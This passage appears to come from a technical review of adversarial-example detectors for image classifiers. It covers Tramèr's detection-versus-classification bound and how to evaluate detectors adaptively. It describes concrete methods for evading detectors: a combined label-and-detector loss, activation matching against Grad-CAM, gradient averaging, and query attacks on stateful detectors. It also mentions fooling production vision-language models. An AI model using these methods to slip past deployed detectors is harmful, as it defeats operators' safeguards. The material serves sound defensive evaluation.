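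*GraphRectify* (2026), by the same two researchers, moves detectors from one classifier to another and also ends with attacks on both the label and the detector at once. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* found that a patch defence built on a diffusion model, which is random, resisted adaptive attacks better than a comparable defence. It attributes this to the randomness, which makes an attack harder to train. The result may reflect a weak attack more than a strong defence, because Tramèr and colleagues often got past random defences by averaging gradients over the randomness.

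Adaptive testing matters at least as much for vision-language models. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) fooled production models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with perturbations computed on public image encoders. They argue that even a defence that stops 95% of attempts would not be enough, because the attacker can try many variants through the model's API or a private account and publish only one that works. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, 45 attempts would give a 90% chance of at least one success. PIP's detection rates of 96% and more were measured on attacks that made no effort to evade it, so they don't show what share of attempts it would stop if the attacker were trying to evade it.

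### Detection is nearly as hard as classification

There is also a general reason to doubt very high detection rates. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proves that a robust detector could be turned into a classifier that is robust to perturbations half as large.

Take a clean image $x$ and a classifier with a detector attached. Suppose that the system accepts $x$ and labels it correctly, and that for every image within distance $e$ of $x$ it either gives the right label or rejects the image. Now someone submits an image $z$ within $e/2$ of $x$. If the system accepts $z$, its label is right. If it rejects $z$, search all the images within $e/2$ of $z$ for any image $w$ that the system accepts. The search can't come back empty, because $x$ is one such image. And whatever it finds lies within $e$ of $x$:

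$$d(x, w) \le d(x, z) + d(z, w) \le \tfrac{e}{2} + \tfrac{e}{2} = e$$

So the label of $w$ is right, and the search has classified $z$ correctly without needing to know $x$.

Suppose the clean cat image is at 0 on a number line and $e$ is 1. The system accepts inputs from -0.3 to 0.4 as cats, rejects those from 0.4 to 1.1, and accepts those beyond 1.1 as dogs. It rejects an input at 0.5, but a search within $e/2$ of that input covers 0 to 1, where the only accepted inputs are classified as cats. An input at 0.8 is more than $e/2$ from the original, and its search covers 0.3 to 1.3, which includes inputs accepted as cats and others accepted as dogs. This is why the guarantee covers only half the distance.

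The search is usually infeasible. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, it covers a region with 150,528 dimensions, and gradient descent may not find an accepted point. The theorem therefore doesn't provide a usable classifier or show that robust detection is impossible, but it lets us compare a claim about detection with what robust classifiers have achieved. The search needs no extra training data, and Tramèr argues that a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does. He concedes that nobody knows whether unlimited computation during classification would help.

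To make the comparison, he converts published error rates into a lower bound on the share of images that the system handles correctly:

$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\ge\; 1 - \text{false positives} - \text{missed attacks} - \text{classifier error}$$

One paper claimed robust accuracy of at least 75% for its CIFAR-10 detector at an $L_2$ distance of 2.9. The best robust classifier Tramèr could find reached 30% at half that distance. Of 14 published detectors, 12 implied a classifier more robust than the best available, yet none of their papers mentioned such a breakthrough. More likely, the attacks used to test these detectors were too weak.

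The same calculation works for Fong and Vedaldi's deletion-mask detector, which wasn't among the 14. It was 93.6% accurate on ImageNet at a budget of 8 brightness levels. If it made both kinds of error equally often and the classifier got 30% of clean photographs wrong, the calculation gives a robust accuracy of at least 57% at four levels. That would be remarkable, because Tramèr's comparison classifier reached 55% at a budget of one level. Fong and Vedaldi never claimed that their figure held for every attack, and this result is a good reason not to read it that way. For Vashagh and Razavi-Far's detector, the calculation gives about 30% on CIFAR-10 under PGD. The best classifier reaches 79% at half the detector's budget, so their reported result is quite plausible.

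Passing the check isn't evidence that a detector is robust. The two detectors that passed were the attribution-masking method of Jha and colleagues and the noise test from *The Odds are Odd*. Adaptive attacks later reduced the noise test's detection rate to zero. The argument also doesn't cover patches, because the usual measure of a patch's size doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality, which the proof needs.

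A robust classifier can also be turned into a robust detector. If a classifier is right everywhere within $e/2$ of a clean image, a detector can reject any input that has a differently labelled image within $e/2$ of it. A wrongly labelled input within $e$ of the clean image can't get through, because the point halfway between the two would need both labels. But the detector also rejects clean images on which the classifier isn't robust. Results from methods with mathematical guarantees closely match this factor of two in distance. On CIFAR-10, one method proves 39% robust accuracy for classification at 4/255, and another proves 37% with detection at 8/255.

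### What a test of a map-based detector needs

A sound test needs a stated budget for the attacker, consisting of a distance measure and a limit. AmI's paper gave neither. The limit also has to be small enough that the attacker can't simply replace the picture. One MNIST detector in Tramèr's survey was claimed to be robust at an $L_2$ distance of 8.9, which is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker with that budget can often replace the picture outright. A detector can be robust under one distance measure and fail under another, so the test should cover at least two, with limits of comparable size for the pictures in question.

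The attack then has to target the label and the detector's actual score together. A map-based detector makes this awkward, because it reads the map for the predicted class, and the map jumps whenever the prediction changes. Tramèr and colleagues' attack on the class-by-class detectors suggests a way round. Fix a wrong class $t$, let $s_t(x')$ be the score that the detector gives to the map for $t$, and minimise

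$$\begin{cases} \max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t & \text{while } t \text{ leads by less than } \kappa \\ s_t(x') & \text{once it leads by } \kappa \end{cases}$$

The attacker repeats this for every wrong class and keeps the best result. The attacker doesn't have to tune a weight between the two goals, and the attack targets only the map that the detector will use.

Some maps allow an even simpler attack. Tramèr and colleagues often succeeded by making an image's internal activations match those of a clean image from another class, which fooled one combined classifier and detector on CIFAR-10 every time. The Grad-CAM map and the label both depend on the image only through the activations of the last convolutional layer. An adversarial image that copied those activations exactly from a clean image of a goose would therefore get both the label "goose" and the goose's heat map, and the attacker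 would need only first derivatives. The match won't be exact within a small perturbation budget, but any test of a Grad-CAM detector should include this attack. It also applies to SHAP signatures, which depend only on the penultimate layer, but not to gradient or leave-one-out maps, which depend on every layer.

#### Checking that the gradients work

A failed attack is evidence of robustness only if the attack could have worked. The zero second derivatives of ReLU networks, for example, can stall an attack on a gradient map. The simplest check is to take a small step of size $h$ against the gradient $g$ of the detector's score and see whether the score on the real system falls by roughly the predicted amount:

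$$s_t(x' - h g) - s_t(x') \approx -h\,\|g\|_2^2$$

If the detector's statistic doesn't give the attacker a useful gradient, the attacker needs a smoother stand-in for the network or the statistic. Vision transformers usually use smooth activation functions, so their gradient maps avoid the problem that ReLU causes.

Tramèr and colleagues attacked a defence whose activation function makes the network's output jump when the input changes by less than 0.1%. Their attack averaged gradients over 20,000 random nearby points and reduced the network's accuracy to zero.

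Several further checks are cheap:

- With an unlimited budget, the attack should nearly always succeed. The attacker could submit a clean picture of class $t$, which a detector with a 5% false positive rate accepts about 95% of the time.
- More steps and more restarts should stop making a difference.
- An attack that uses no gradients should not beat one that does.
- An adaptive attack should do clearly better than an oblivious one. For one defence in the 2020 study the two did about equally well, and the adaptive attack turned out to be badly designed.

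Passing all of these doesn't prove that no better attack exists. A designer also can't rely on an automatic tool such as AutoAttack, a standard bundle of attacks for classifiers. AutoAttack doesn't apply directly to detectors, and it only partly succeeded on two defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke completely.

#### Reporting the result

Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting at least the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate. When attacks are rare, even a 1% false positive rate means most alarms are false, so results at lower false positive rates matter too.

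The AUC is especially misleading in an adaptive test, because the attacker can stop lowering an image's score once it is just under the threshold. The adversarial images then still score higher than most clean ones, which keeps the AUC high even though the detector catches none of them. The designer has to rerun the attack for each threshold and count the images that the classifier mislabels and the detector accepts. The clean images should include those the classifier gets wrong.

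The report should also say how much harder it is to fool the detector and classifier together than the classifier alone. The attacker may need a larger change to the picture, more computing time or more queries, or may fail more often. The difference matters in practice, because a change five times larger is no obstacle if nobody can see it, while tens of thousands of queries may be a serious one if the operator is watching. Designers should also publish their code. Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild seven of the ten detectors they studied because the code was not available, even on request.

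### Where a beaten detector is still useful

A detector that a white-box attack can defeat may still catch attackers who don't know about it or don't adapt to it. Many attackers will presumably run published code with its default settings. But the operator shouldn't count on secrecy for long, because attacks developed on a copy transferred well to the original in Carlini and Wagner's tests.

A map-based detector is more useful when the attacker has no copy of the system to practise on, because each failed attempt then risks a lockout or a human review. Detectors that monitor a user's sequence of queries are designed for this situation. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) tested two attacks that repeatedly query the classifier. Neither succeeded against the paper's own detector, but against an earlier one called Blacklight they succeeded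 35% and 55% of the time on ImageNet, after an average of about 23,000 and 41,000 queries. An adaptive attack got past the new detector, but only by adding a lot of noise to the image. A map-based detector could inspect each image while a detector of this kind monitors the sequence. Neither helps much against an attacker who prepares the image on a different model and submits it once.

A new detector is also useful for finding past attacks in stored images, because the attackers couldn't have adapted to a detector that didn't exist yet. A person would still need to check the flagged images, because most would probably be innocent. The classifier would have labelled some of these innocent images wrongly or with little confidence, and an operator may want to find them even if nobody has attacked the system.
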